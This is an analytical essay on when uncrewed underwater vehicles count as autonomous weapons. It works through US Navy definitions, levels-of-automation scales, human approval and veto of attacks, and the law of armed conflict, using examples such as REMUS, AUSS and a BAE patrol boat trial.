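# When an unmanned underwater vehicle counts as an autonomous weapon

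## Crewless underwater vehicles and the steps of an attack

An unmanned underwater vehicle (UUV) is a self-propelled craft that works submerged with nobody aboard. Marine scientists use UUVs to map the seabed and sample the water. Oil and gas companies use them to inspect and repair underwater structures. Navies use them to hunt mines and to watch stretches of sea that crewed ships could not easily cover, and a few UUVs carry weapons.

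An autonomous weapon is, roughly, a weapon that can select and attack a target without any further human decision. When applied to an underwater vehicle, "autonomous" usually describes how the craft navigates, whereas for a weapon it describes who or what chooses to use force. A vehicle can be autonomous in either sense without being autonomous in the other.

### The families of craft

A remotely operated vehicle (ROV) is connected to a ship by a cable that carries commands and usually power. A person on the ship steers it while watching its camera and sonar images. The US National Research Council's *Undersea Vehicles and National Needs* (1996) defines the ROV by its tether and by "direct real-time control". Because the cable usually supplies power, an ROV can stay down for as long as its machinery works and its operators can keep steering it, but it cannot go further from the ship than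 the cable allows.

An autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV) has no cable, but it may still have an operator. *What is the difference between an AUV and a ROV?*, an explainer from the US ocean agency NOAA, describes the typical case, in which the vehicle carries out its survey "without operator intervention" and then returns to a pre-programmed spot, where people download the data. The National Research Council counts a vehicle as an AUV if it is totally pre-programmed, but also if an operator monitors it and revises its instructions over a data link. Another NOAA page, *What is an AUV?*, describes AUVs as independent of humans but also as programmed or controlled by operators on a vessel or on shore.

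Gliders are also untethered, but they have no propeller. A glider changes its buoyancy to sink and rise, and its wings turn that vertical movement into slow forward travel, which uses very little energy. The Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution (WHOI) lists a glider called Spray among its vehicles. It also lists a hybrid, Nereus, which travels freely for wide surveys and is attached to a cable for sampling, so it can belong to both the untethered and tethered families in one expedition.

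One of the earliest untethered craft was SPURV, the Self-Propelled Underwater Research Vehicle, built at the University of Washington. It is usually dated to 1957, although Widditsch (1973), in *SPURV*, a report from the laboratory that built it, mentions only "about ten years" of development by then. SPURV was 3.1 metres long, weighed 430 kilograms and could dive to 3,600 metres. It had no cable, but its mother ship tracked it by sound out to about two kilometres and could control it with 16 coded commands (one of them a spare) to climb, dive, turn, stop its motor and so on. To guard against errors, the craft acted on a command only after receiving it twice in a row. The motor stopped after three minutes without a tracking pulse. After another 14 minutes without one, it restarted and drove the craft to the surface.

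AUVs were first used in mine warfare in 2003, according to *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies in the Maritime Environment* (2015), a paper from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). Coalition forces wanted to bring supply ships into the Iraqi port of Umm Qasr, but Iraqi forces had mined the channels. The Office of Naval Research's *Men, Mammals, and Machines* (2003) describes how the US Navy divided up the work. A small AUV called REMUS, light enough for two people to carry, did only the initial search. An operator programmed it on a laptop, and it swept the channel with side-scan sonar, which builds a picture of the seabed from echoes on either side of the craft. After the sonar images were processed, trained dolphins inspected the suspicious objects and reported back to their handlers. Navy and Marine Corps personnel then did the demolition.

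WHOI, whose engineers developed REMUS, reports that Navy officers estimated each vehicle did the work of 12 to 16 divers. Mine clearance remains a main naval use of such craft. ExecutiveGov's *Top 5 UUV and USV Use Cases at the Navy* (2026) reports that crewless craft are hunting mines in the Strait of Hormuz this year. Britain is buying a much larger REMUS that can run for up to 110 hours. According to the Ministry of Defence's *£142 million Navy investment strengthens UK security and British jobs*, human analysts still review the sonar data from a safe distance.

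### Steering, mission and payload

The control system of any of these vehicles has at least three separate jobs. It steers, which means holding a course, depth and speed. It manages the mission, including where to go next, when to turn back and what to do if something fails. And it operates the payload, which is whatever the vehicle is there to carry, such as a sonar, a robot arm or an explosive charge.

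SPURV had different hardware for each job. A gyroscope and a rudder kept it within about two degrees of its heading, while a pressure sensor and elevators held its depth. The run programmer timed the run, ended it and dealt with abnormal situations. The thermometers and other instruments on the nose did not affect where the craft went.

The same division appears in current naval software. *PEO USC Science and Technology Directorate Portfolio and UMAA Overview* (Wilhelm, 2023) presents the US Navy's standard architecture for the software aboard its unmanned surface and underwater craft. Three of the architecture's eight software groups match the jobs above: "maneuver operations", "mission management" and "sensor and effector management". The rest cover functions such as communications and engine status. An effector is a device that acts on its surroundings, such as a gripper or a weapon. The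 architecture is partly meant to let the Navy reuse software across different vehicles, though Wilhelm warns that it is not "plug and play" and that fitting the pieces together still takes engineering. Even so, it makes it easier to change what a vehicle carries without changing the software that steers it, so you can infer very little about who controls a vehicle's payload from the fact that it steers itself.

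The terminology starts to become misleading with mission management. AUSS, an older US Navy search vehicle, could break off a sonar sweep when it picked out a "target", go in close to photograph it, and then resume the sweep where it had left off. The National Research Council describes this as mission logic, and it was impressive for 1996. It would be accurate to say that AUSS selected targets without human intervention, but survey engineers use "target" to mean an object worth a closer look, and AUSS did nothing to its targets except photograph them.

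### From detection to assessment

An attack has roughly six steps. Armed forces divide the sequence differently and use different names for the parts, but the tasks are much the same.

- **Detect:** notice that something is there, such as an echo or a noise that stands out from the background.
- **Classify:** settle what kind of thing it is, a mine-like object and not a rock, or a warship and not a ferry.
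- **Identify:** establish what this one is, down to the model of mine or the particular ship and whose it is.
- **Select:** decide that this is the thing to attack.
- **Engage:** use force against it.
- **Assess:** find out what the force did, and whether to use more.

Minehunters use the first three words in this order and fold most of the rest into "neutralisation", which is what Baird Maritime's *Unmanned Craft News Roundup* calls the last step performed by the Belgian navy's new robots. The difference between classifying and identifying has practical consequences. Commander Herman Lammers, who directs NATO's centre for naval mine warfare, explains in Marine Technology News' *Getting to the Bottom of the Navies' Mine Warfare Challenges* that an operator can classify a mine buried under the seabed but cannot identify it. Ships pose a similar problem. Each type of ship has a characteristic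 sound, its acoustic signature, and UNIDIR considers that systems listening for these signatures can already tell enemy warships from protected vessels on the high seas with a high degree of certainty. It is less sure about crowded waters. A ship's signature also changes as its parts wear out or a shipyard refits it.

The three steps before selection (detection, classification and identification) produce information, and better sensors can improve all of them. Selection is a decision about what to do with that information. A commander may know exactly which enemy warship is passing and still leave it alone, because a ceasefire is an hour away or because sinking it would reveal a position. Most definitions of autonomous weapons focus on selecting and engaging targets, and that focus seems right.

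### A survey vehicle with a warhead

A survey vehicle much like REMUS follows a programmed route, chooses its own method of navigation and returns with sonar images. Nobody would call it a weapon, but its owners could remove some of the instruments and fit a warhead.

Suppose an operator has examined the sonar images, found an enemy ammunition barge at its mooring, and sent the vehicle back to it. The vehicle finds its own way, steering around obstacles that were not in its instructions. It stops beside the barge, transmits an image by sound and holds its position. The warhead detonates only if the operator sends the command.

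The roles can also be reversed in a vehicle with the same warhead. The operator steers it by cable the whole time, up and down the approach to a harbour. Software on board compares incoming sounds with a target profile, a stored pattern such as the engine noise of one class of warship, and sets off the warhead as soon as it finds a match. The operator does not know which ship will trigger the warhead, or whether any will.

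| Task | Self-steering, operator fires | Cable-steered, software fires |
|---|---|---|
| Steer | Vehicle | Operator |
| Manage the mission | Vehicle | Operator |
| Detect | Vehicle's sonar | Vehicle's microphones |
| Classify | Operator | Software |
| Identify | Operator | Nobody |
| Select | Operator | Software |
| Engage | Operator | Software |
| Assess | Operator, with a second vehicle | Operator, from the ship |

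Only the cable-steered version looks like an autonomous weapon, although it moves like an ordinary ROV. The self-steering version is an autonomous underwater vehicle, but a person makes every decision about its use of force.

A navy would have little reason to build this arrangement, but weapons with much the same division of labour have been at sea for decades. UNIDIR mentions Aegis, a shipborne air and missile defence system that its users programme to detect, track and engage whatever matches stored signatures, while the crew steers the ship in the normal way. The paper's other example is the Captor mine, a tethered torpedo that does not navigate while it waits. It lies dormant until an object with a matching signature passes, and no person takes part at the moment of attack.

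Manufacturers already offer underwater vehicles that can carry either a warhead or another payload. Janes (2025) reports that the American company Anduril has launched Copperhead, a family of fast AUVs with a flexible payload space intended for munitions, among other uses. An executive called the armed variant a "subsea effector or torpedo". Underwater drones may also have been used in combat. Ukraine claims to have used them to hit a submarine in Novorossiysk harbour in December 2025, which Marine Technology News' *New Year, New Gear* (2026) reports with the caveat "if accurate".

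The harder case combines the two versions. The vehicle has no cable, steers itself, patrols for weeks and strikes whatever matches a profile that someone loaded before launch. People chose the profile, the patrol area and the length of the patrol, but nobody chose the particular ship, so it is unclear whether a person selected the target. One could argue that choosing a class of warship in a closed stretch of water selects a target, though early and in general terms. One could also argue that a decision made before the ship came near does not count as selecting that ship. The facts are the same on both readings, so more engineering detail will not settle the question.

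### What the law asks of an attacker

The law of armed conflict partly limits when these decisions can be made. Its basic rules on attacks apply at sea as they do on land. UNIDIR treats this as beyond dispute, but finds comparatively little treaty law on how to apply the rules at sea. Distinction requires an attacker to tell military targets from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The duty to take precautions in attack requires the attacker to do everything feasible to check the target and keep civilian harm down, including calling off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

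Distinction rests largely on classifying and identifying targets, so a good enough target profile might let a patrolling vehicle meet much of that requirement, at least in open water. Proportionality requires facts that a profile does not contain. For example, matching a warship's engine noise does not reveal a crowded ferry passing close alongside it. The duty to call off an attack depends on someone still being able to do so. An operator who fires by command can, but an officer who loaded a profile three weeks ago may know that the ship is carrying prisoners, or that the war has ended, and have no way to tell the vehicle, because radio hardly penetrates seawater.

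Whether a crewless underwater vehicle counts as an autonomous weapon depends largely on what people decided before it submerged and whether they could still change those decisions afterwards. The question is which decisions people must make, and when, for it not to count as one.

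## What the standard definition of an unmanned underwater vehicle says

The closest thing to a standard definition of a UUV covers human control, but only of the vehicle and its mission. It appears in the opening chapter of the US Navy's *The Navy Unmanned Undersea Vehicle (UUV) Master Plan* (2004), which set out what the Navy wanted UUVs to do, what sizes to build and which technologies to fund.

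Under the standard definition, an unmanned underwater vehicle is a "self-propelled submersible" that operates in one of two ways. It can be "fully autonomous", which the Navy explains in brackets as "pre-programmed or real-time adaptive mission control", or it can work under "minimal supervisory control". It must also be "untethered except, possibly, for data links such as a fiber optic cable". Nothing in the definition concerns weapons or targets.

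### Propulsion, depth and cables

"Self-propelled" excludes anything that another craft must tow, as well as buoys that drift with the current. The Pentagon's definition of an unmanned surface vehicle did not include this requirement. *Legal Issues Relating to Unmanned Maritime Systems* (Norris, 2013) added it after two participants in a US Naval War College workshop confirmed that it was essential. Without it, many scientific buoys could have counted as unmanned vehicles.

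A UUV does not need a propeller, and it does not have to keep moving. One UUV the US Navy had in mind was an expendable navigation marker. It would travel 10 to 20 nautical miles to its position, lie still for up to three days, and release a beacon at a preset time or on command.

"Submersible" here means able to submerge completely, though a UUV may still come up to raise an antenna. A semi-submersible does not qualify, because part of it always stays above the water.

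The last clause permits a cable if it carries only data. The Navy contrasts this with "hard-tethered" craft such as ROVs, and lists a lower risk of getting tangled in underwater obstructions as one practical advantage of having no hard tether. A thin optical fibre that unspools behind the craft restricts it much less than a power cable does. But the fibre can carry enough data for somebody to steer the craft the whole way, so the lack of a hard tether is weak evidence about whether a person is in control.

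### "Real-time" does not mean that a person is steering

The definition allows three modes of control. In pre-programmed control, the craft follows instructions set before launch, as REMUS did at Umm Qasr. In real-time adaptive mission control, onboard software changes the plan in response to sensor data. AUSS did something like this when it interrupted its sweeps to take photographs. In minimal supervisory control, a person sets the goals and occasionally intervenes while the craft carries out the steps.

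In the Navy's definition, "real-time adaptive mission control" refers to software that responds to events as they happen. The phrase appears in the brackets that explain "fully autonomous", and a craft that somebody was steering would not be fully autonomous. Human involvement comes after the brackets, under supervisory control. The phrase can easily be misread because "real-time" and "mission control" suggest people monitoring the craft over a live link. The National Research Council's definition of an ROV adds to the confusion because it uses a similar phrase, "direct real-time control", to mean steering by a person.

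Two of the three modes therefore need no human after launch, though people may still get involved. For example, a pre-programmed craft could surface halfway along its route to pick up new orders, which would move it towards supervisory control, but it can finish the mission without any contact.

The misreading would do most harm with an armed craft. Suppose a manufacturer offers a navy an armed UUV with real-time adaptive mission control, and a parliamentary committee takes this to mean that an operator will be watching. In this mode, the people who launch the craft know less about what it will do than in either of the other two, including the pre-programmed mode, where somebody has at least read the route. The committee would approve it believing that it was the most closely supervised of the three.

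The definition also gives no threshold for "minimal" supervision. Presumably an operator who sends one correction a day provides minimal supervision and one who sends a correction every ten seconds does not, but the Navy does not say how frequent corrections must be before a craft stops being a UUV.

Under the Master Plan's definition, a UUV can be "fully autonomous" and still make almost no decisions. One example is the Mk 39 EMATT, which Norris counts among the Navy's UUVs. It is a practice target that follows a pre-programmed route and makes noise so that crews can train in hunting submarines.

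Norris also uses the phrase in two stronger senses. In his glossary, which borrows from the Navy's later plan for surface craft, it describes a vehicle that makes its own decisions from launch to recovery. In his chapter on weapons, it describes an armed craft that makes every decision "from identification to classification to firing". Each sense is reasonable in its context, but a reader who read the weapons chapter's meaning into the UUV definition would wrongly conclude that the Navy's ordinary survey craft choose targets and fire on them.

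### What the plan leaves out

Right after the definition, the US Navy says the plan does not address towed systems, hard-tethered craft such as ROVs, craft that cannot fully submerge, semi-submersibles, or bottom crawlers, which drive along the seabed.

The definition already excludes most of the items on the list. A towed sonar does not propel itself, an ROV has a hard tether, and a surface craft cannot submerge. Bottom crawlers are the exception, because one with its own battery and no cable moves itself, works underwater and can follow a program. It seems to meet every clause of the definition, so only the note about the plan's scope excludes it.

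Whether a crawler can count as a UUV depends on whether the list of exclusions is part of the definition. The Navy introduces the list with "This document does not address", which limits only the document's scope and leaves open the possibility that a crawler is a UUV covered by another document. Norris copied the definition into his glossary word for word but introduced the list with "Excluded from this definition are", which means that a crawler is not a UUV. He may not have intended to change the meaning.

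Scope also more plausibly explains some of the other omissions. The Navy was coordinating the UUV plan with a separate plan for surface craft. The surface plan, published in 2007, included semi-submersibles, among them a "Snorkeler" class about seven metres long for towing mine-hunting gear.

### Broader and narrower usage

By 2013 Norris considered the Master Plan partly outdated, though still the most recent and comprehensive public doctrine on UUVs. Legal writers have often preferred wider categories. *Unmanned Naval Vehicles at Sea* (McLaughlin, 2011) treats surface and underwater craft together, and Schmitt and Goddard write about "unmanned maritime systems". Norris also reprints the Pentagon's definition of unmanned maritime systems, which covers unmanned vehicles that "displace water at rest" and so includes almost any that float or sink.

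Veal, Tsimplis and Serdy, in *The legal status and operation of unmanned maritime vehicles*, define their category by the capacity for "controlled, self-propelled movement in water" with nobody aboard. This keeps the first clause of the Navy's definition and drops the modes of control. They treat autonomy as varying between craft and expect compliance with shipping rules to become harder as it increases. Their definition suits a legal inquiry better than the Navy's would, because a lawyer asking which rules bind a crewless craft wants it to stay in the category when somebody takes over the steering.

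Ethicists use the term more loosely. *When Robots Rule the Waves?* (Sparrow and Lucas, 2016) refers to "autonomous UUVs" as though these were one kind of UUV among others. The adjective is nearly redundant under the Navy's definition, since every UUV is either fully autonomous or close to it. Sparrow and Lucas seem to add it because they often have in mind something more capable, a large submersible that could eventually do everything a crewed submarine does. They also explain why a navy might treat autonomy as part of what a UUV is. Any signal a submersible sends could give away its position, so they think an effective one must be able to operate alone.

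The broadest common usage of "UUV" includes ROVs. Inside Unmanned Systems, a trade magazine, divides UUVs into ROVs and AUVs, so a craft that somebody steers by cable counts as a UUV. This is arguably the more natural reading of the words, since an ROV is a vehicle that works underwater with nobody aboard. Grouping the two also makes commercial sense, because both do survey and inspection work. The magazine reported a forecast that the UUV market would reach $5.2 billion by 2022, largely because of demand for surveys, seabed mapping and pipeline inspections.

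Either usage is fine if a writer uses it consistently. The sentence "UUVs work with little or no human supervision" is true by definition in the Navy's sense and false in the magazine's. A writer who switches senses partway through an argument can seem to have shown that a craft is autonomous after showing only that nobody is aboard.

The name has changed since 2004. The Master Plan uses "undersea", but the Pentagon used "unmanned underwater vehicle" in its December 2016 statement demanding that China return a craft it had seized in the South China Sea. *Contemporary Legal Challenges Posed by Unmanned Maritime Systems in the Underwater Environment* (Park, 2026) quotes that statement.

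Park, head of the Royal Navy's legal branch, treats the vocabulary as unsettled. UUV can stand for "unmanned underwater vehicle", "uncrewed underwater vehicle" or "uncrewed underwater vessel". Other terms on his list are more confusing because "underwater autonomous vessel" shares the initials UAV with aerial drones, and "unmanned sub-surface vehicle" shares USV with surface vehicles.

Park distinguishes between "unmanned" systems, which have no humans on board, and "uncrewed" systems, which have no crew but may carry passengers or specialists. A self-steering craft that delivered divers to a wreck would therefore be uncrewed but not unmanned. Neither word specifies how much control anyone has from outside the craft, which was the distinctive part of the 2004 definition. It is unclear whether the US Navy has formally replaced that definition, or whether its allies share one.

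### Four test cases

A glider, a cable-steered inspection vehicle, a drifting mine and a wire-guided torpedo each put pressure on a different part of the Navy's wording.

| Clause | Glider | Cable-steered inspection vehicle | Drifting mine | Wire-guided torpedo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-propelled | Yes, by changing its buoyancy | Yes | No | Yes |
| Submersible | Yes | Yes | Depends on the mine | Yes |
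| Autonomous or minimally supervised | Yes | No, a pilot steers throughout | Has no route to control | Yes, unless an operator steers throughout |
| Untethered except for data | Yes | No, the cable supplies power | Yes | Yes, the wire carries only data |
| UUV? | Yes | No | No | Usually |

Gliders easily meet the definition. The US Navy places them in its smallest class of UUV, the "man-portable" craft, and The Strategist's *How should the law treat underwater maritime autonomous vehicles?* applies the term to China's Seawing, a small torpedo-shaped glider. The craft that China seized in 2016 was also a glider.

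The Master Plan stretches the first clause further by envisaging small UUVs that "drift with the currents" while they take measurements at different depths. Such a craft might propel itself only up and down, and it is debatable whether that makes it self-propelled in any useful sense.

An ordinary inspection ROV does not meet the standard definition because it has a power cable and a pilot steers it continuously. With a battery and an optical fibre instead of the power cable, it would satisfy the tether clause but still not meet the definition because of the pilot's continuous control. The magazine's broader usage would count both versions as UUVs.

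The drifting mine doesn't meet the definition because it cannot move itself. This seems right, but it depends entirely on the word "self-propelled". If a mine could adjust its own depth as it drifted, the Navy would have trouble excluding it while still including the drifting survey craft.

A wire-guided torpedo is hard to classify under this definition. It propels itself underwater and trails a thin wire or optical fibre back to the submarine that fired it. The definition permits this link because it carries commands and data but no power. Whether the torpedo qualifies therefore depends on how much the operator controls it. An operator who steers it all the way to the target exercises more than minimal supervision, so it does not qualify. If the operator makes a few corrections and then lets the torpedo's own sonar find the ship, it qualifies. If the wire snaps early and the torpedo continues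 by itself, it is fully autonomous.

Even a straight-running torpedo of the First World War meets the standard definition, because the crew set its depth and course before firing it. Under this definition, a torpedo that nobody can control after launch counts as a UUV more clearly than one that operators can still guide.

It is hard to argue that "submersible" implies a craft that comes back, because the US Navy's own plans included some UUVs that were expendable and others that would have the option of scuttling themselves when they finished. Size doesn't distinguish UUVs from torpedoes either, since one of the Navy's four classes is 21 inches across, the diameter of a standard torpedo tube.

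The Navy's mobile mine is an even closer match. Norris describes how a modified torpedo carries this mine to a chosen spot, where it shuts down and waits. It moves the way the expendable navigation marker does, but Norris does not treat it as an unmanned maritime system because it is "a system built around a weapon". That distinction is sensible, but it is not part of his glossary definition, which the mobile mine appears to satisfy.

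### Whether the omission is a defect

The US Navy could have excluded most torpedoes by requiring that a UUV normally be recoverable, as some legal definitions of unmanned maritime systems do. Excluding all weapons would have caused more trouble, because the Navy wanted some of its UUVs to carry them. The plan ranks nine missions, from surveillance first to "time critical strike" last, in which a UUV would launch a weapon from close to its target or leave a store of weapons nearby. Large UUVs might also lay mines. The plan's most ambitious idea is a UUV that finds, identifies and destroys an enemy without help, which the Navy admitted was futuristic.

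Other missions in the same plan involve no weapon. In one, a UUV would wait outside a port, follow an enemy submarine as it left and hand over the pursuit to other forces. The planners wanted a small number of vehicle sizes that could take different payloads, so they had good reason to define the vehicle without reference to what it carried. They were dividing up research money and missions, and the definition didn't need to mention weapons for that purpose.

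The Navy's definition of a UUV becomes a problem if somebody uses it to work out which weapons are autonomous. Of the two armed craft compared earlier, the definition counts the one that steers itself but fires only on an operator's command as a highly autonomous UUV. It excludes the cable-steered one, even though that craft's software decides when to fire, which makes it the greater concern for anyone worried about machines choosing targets.

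## How degrees of human supervision are told apart

The US Navy's definition of a UUV doesn't specify how much supervisory control is "minimal", but engineers have tried to distinguish finer degrees of supervision. In a typical case of supervisory control, an operator programs a robot arm on the seabed to unscrew a nut, presses a button to start the routine, and takes back the controls only if the nut jams.

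The best-known scale comes from undersea work. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people remotely control underwater vehicles (teleoperators), especially the vehicles' arms and sensors, for jobs such as searching the seabed and recovering objects. Verplank's *Display Aids for Remote Control of Untethered Undersea Vehicles* describes craft without a cable at the time as limited to simple tracks that were either pre-programmed or target-seeking.

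Sheridan and Verplank did not think anyone could yet build a fully autonomous robot for this work. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues write in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (2011) that the pair proposed levels of automation to get some of the benefits without one. According to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan and Verplank also wanted to counter the popular view that a system was either automated or not.

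### Ten levels for one decision

Most people know the scale from a condensed version published in 2000. The table applies that version to the decision of whether to release a torpedo at a sonar contact (an object the sonar has detected).

| Level | What happens | The person's part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The operator studies the sonar, picks a contact and fires, with no help from the software | Does everything |
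| 2 | The software lists every contact the torpedo could attack | Chooses and fires |
| 3 | The software shortlists a few contacts | Chooses and fires |
| 4 | The software recommends one contact | Accepts or rejects it, and fires |
| 5 | The software recommends one contact and fires if the operator agrees | Approves |
| 6 | The software announces an attack and fires when a time limit runs out | Can veto |
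| 7 | The software fires, then always reports it | Hears afterwards |
| 8 | The software fires and reports only if asked | Hears afterwards, on request |
| 9 | The software fires and reports only if its own rules call for it | May never hear |
| 10 | The software fires and ignores the operator | None |

Discussions of autonomous weapons usually reduce this scale to three positions. A person is "in the loop" if each attack needs their approval, "on the loop" if they can veto it, and "out of the loop" if they can do neither once the system is running. A person is therefore in the loop at levels 1 to 5, on the loop at level 6, and out of the loop at levels 7 to 10.

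If the operator does nothing, a craft at level 5 holds its torpedo and a craft at level 6 fires it. This difference matters a great deal under water, where an operator's silence may only mean that a message did not get through. *Autonomy and Unmanned Vehicles* (MahmoudZadeh, Powers and Bairam Zadeh, 2020) states that AUVs can exchange data with an operator only before and after a mission. That is not true of all AUVs, since even SPURV took coded commands by sound. But where it is true, an armed craft at level 5 would never fire, because the operator could not approve the shot, and one at level 6 would fire every time, because the operator could not veto it.

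The 2000 version of level 6 also guarantees the human less time to intervene than the original did. It gives the human "a restricted time to veto", whereas in the original, as Johnson and colleagues quote it, the computer informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it". A ten-second countdown satisfies the later wording but probably not the earlier one.

Telling operators about an attack afterwards, as at level 7, can still be useful if the weapon fires repeatedly. The crew of an automatic gun might hear about the first burst and prevent the second, which would put them on the loop for the engagement as a whole. If a vehicle has only one warhead, the report comes too late to affect the attack.

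Numbering the levels also makes their order look neater than it is. Johnson and colleagues point out that whoever draws up the options may have more power than the person who picks from them, if that person has no other way of knowing what the options were. At level 3, an operator in the loop might choose freely among three contacts without knowing that the software had already made most of the decision by discarding a fourth, the only warship.

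### From a to d by way of b and c

Engineers usually apply grades of human supervision to a vehicle's journey. Atyabi, MahmoudZadeh and Nefti-Meziani (2020), in *Current Advancements on Autonomous Mission Planning and Management Systems*, imagine an AUV that must travel from point a to point d by way of b and c, through a strong current and past obstacles.

Under human operation, a person steers the vehicle the whole way. When an obstacle or sudden turbulence appears between two points on the route, the operator judges how serious it is and pilots the vehicle past it. The operator may then skip one of the remaining points to make up the lost time before the battery runs out.

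Under partial autonomy, the operator sets the main waypoints and the vehicle plans its own path between them, adding intermediate points and avoiding collisions. It can't rearrange its tasks, so if it falls behind, the operator decides whether to skip a waypoint or change their order.

With full autonomy, the vehicle makes that decision too. After each point, it compares the time it has taken with the time it expected to take. If it is late, it can plan a new path, reschedule its tasks or change the priority of its objectives. People still supply a proposed sequence of points and information about the area beforehand, so "fully autonomous" describes how the vehicle carries out a mission that people gave it.

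Atyabi and colleagues also tried three other measures of autonomy on these cases. One, from the Draper Laboratory, gave all three vehicles the same result. It measured what a vehicle could do, regardless of where the ability came from, so an AUV with an excellent link to a skilled pilot scored as well as one that managed alone. The Sheridan and Verplank scale at least measures the right thing, which is how work is divided between the human and the machine.

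But none of these versions of the journey involves a weapon, so the grades don't cover who could decide to sink a ship waiting at d.

### The case against a single level

*The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies and recommended that the Pentagon stop using levels of autonomy altogether. The report came from a task force of the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense.

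Its main objection was that a system can be at several levels at once. Some of its functions may need a person in the loop while the computer handles others. The division of work also changes during a mission, as conditions get harder or there is less time to respond. An unmanned craft might follow its route without help, have its sonar data checked by an analyst, and need an operator's permission to fire. These three arrangements have no sensible average, so a single rating such as "level 6" would describe none of them.

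The Defense Science Board argued that Sheridan had offered a vocabulary for describing how a person and a machine were working together at a given moment, and that others had turned it into a series of levels for vehicles to advance through. The original table supports that reading, since its title, which Johnson and colleagues quote, limits it to "a single elemental decisive step". Sheridan later remarked that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected.

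The task force also thought that levels led to bad designs, because they focused attention on the computer instead of the people working with it. It wanted designers to state which mental tasks belonged to people and which to the machine, at each rank of command and in each phase of a mission. The idea had some influence inside the Pentagon. *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015), a briefing on the department's research plans, starts from the task force's framework.

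The Defense Science Board also argues that no system is fully autonomous, because people supervise every system to some degree and software embodies limits that its designers chose. This is true, and it may reassure commanders who worry about losing control of computers. It is less helpful for weapons because it doesn't distinguish an officer who loaded a target profile three weeks ago from an operator at the controls, and the whole dispute about autonomous weapons is over that difference.

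### Applying the scale one function at a time

In 2000, twelve years before the task force's report, Sheridan, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens had already offered a reply to its main objection. They divided a task into acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, each of which could have its own level of automation.

*Human-AI communication for human-human communication* (2022) uses a tool for executive coaches to show how a system can have different levels of automation for different tasks. The software watches the client and picks out notable behaviour without human help, so it is at level 10 for acquiring and analysing information. It leaves the coach to interpret the behaviour and decide what to ask next, so it is at level 1 for choosing and carrying out an action. Most people would find these two ratings quite informative but their average, 5.5,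 useless.

Some researchers think the scale is still flawed even when the task is divided. Johnson and colleagues object that it still treats people and machines as though they worked separately, when each depends on what the other does. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubt that the existing data on human performance can support design decisions in complex workplaces, and question how well the model predicts. These are serious objections to using levels as a guide to design, but *Modeling Human–System Interaction* replies that the levels in the original paper were never meant for that purpose.

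A scale of autonomy can be simpler if it only has to describe existing weapons. A government can find out whether a craft can attack without permission without a theory of human-machine teamwork. But it must define the task carefully because, as Johnson and colleagues observe, virtually any machine is fully autonomous if its task is small enough. For example, a First World War torpedo was fully autonomous at holding its depth.

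For an armed underwater vehicle, the most useful division is between supervision of movement and supervision of force. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) similarly argues for replacing the single scale with two dimensions, automation and human control, because a well-designed system can have a lot of both. The table below compares the two kinds of supervision instead, and most of its examples are variations on the warhead-carrying craft described earlier.

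| | A person approves each attack | A person can veto each attack | A person can do neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person steers | An ROV whose pilot also fires the charge | A cable-steered craft that announces each match and fires unless the pilot stops it | The cable-steered craft whose software fires as soon as it finds a match |
| The vehicle steers itself | The craft that waits beside an ammunition barge for the command to detonate | A patrolling craft that reports each match and fires unless somebody calls it off | The craft that patrols for weeks and strikes whatever fits its profile |

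Going from a to d, from human operation to full autonomy, moves a vehicle from the top row to the bottom but keeps it in the same column.

Supervision of movement and supervision of force can still affect each other. A pilot who cannot stop the software from firing can steer the craft away from a busy harbour. Freedom of movement can also undermine supervision of force. Suppose a vehicle is due to surface at point c so that a human can decide whether the attack should go ahead. If the vehicle is free to reprioritise its objectives, it might reach b late, skip c to save time, and arrive at d without that decision. To prevent this, its designers would have to make the stop at c compulsory or make the warhead unusable without the human's answer.

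Each phase of a mission also needs its own entry in the table, as the Defense Science Board's objection implies. A craft might need approval to fire while it has a link to its operator, then fire at targets that match a profile when the link fails. Its maker could truthfully advertise it as having a human in the loop, but I would place it in the right-hand column because it fires without approval when nobody can reach it.

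### Approval on a fast boat

A recent surface trial gives an example of human approval. The British arms company BAE Systems fitted its Nautomate control system to a 14-metre patrol boat, the P38, and the trade outlet Naval Today describes two scenarios. In one, the boat patrolled an area, identified a simulated threat vessel by itself and chased it. In the other, which added a remotely operated gun, a human operator identified the target as a threat and authorised the engagement, and the system then aimed and fired from about a kilometre away.

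The gun's operator had slightly more to do than level 5 requires. At level 5 the computer may propose the target and the operator only has to agree, whereas BAE says its operator was responsible for both identifying the threat and approving the attack. The approval also covered only one target. The boat therefore belongs in the lower left of the table, with high automation for movement and aiming and low automation for the decision to shoot.

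BAE claims that the system scored direct hits from a kilometre, while a highly trained former Royal Marine working the gun by hand had to get within about 500 metres for comparable results. It also claims that the system used less ammunition and kept up its performance at speed in difficult seas. These are the company's own figures, from a comparison with one gunner. Even if they are right, they measure how well the system hits targets that a person has chosen, so they are no evidence about whether software would choose targets well.

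Software identified the threat in the first scenario and a person did in the second, but the boat and control system were the same. An observer could not tell from the hull or the navigation which arrangement was in use.

BAE uses the same software architecture in Herne, its underwater vehicle. Operator approval of targets is harder to transfer from one craft to another than navigation software, because the operator must receive enough information to judge the target and be able to send back a decision. A submerged vehicle may be unable to send that information or receive the decision.

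### What approval is worth

An operator who can see the target and one who sees only the word "warship" on a screen are both in the loop, but the first knows much more about the target. Theories of meaningful human control are attempts to define how much the operator must know.

Suppose 210 ships pass a patrolling vehicle in a month, and ten of them are enemy warships. The software recognises all ten, but it also mistakes ten of the other 200 ships (5 per cent) for warships. It has classified about 95 per cent of the ships correctly, yet half of its "warship" labels are wrong.

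Suppose software acting alone would label ten warships and ten civilian ships as targets and attack them all. An operator who approves every label would attack the same twenty ships. A more cautious operator who sees only the labels might refuse half of them, but with no way to tell which are wrong, would on average still attack five warships and five civilian ships. This halves the number of attacks but leaves the proportion of mistakes unchanged.

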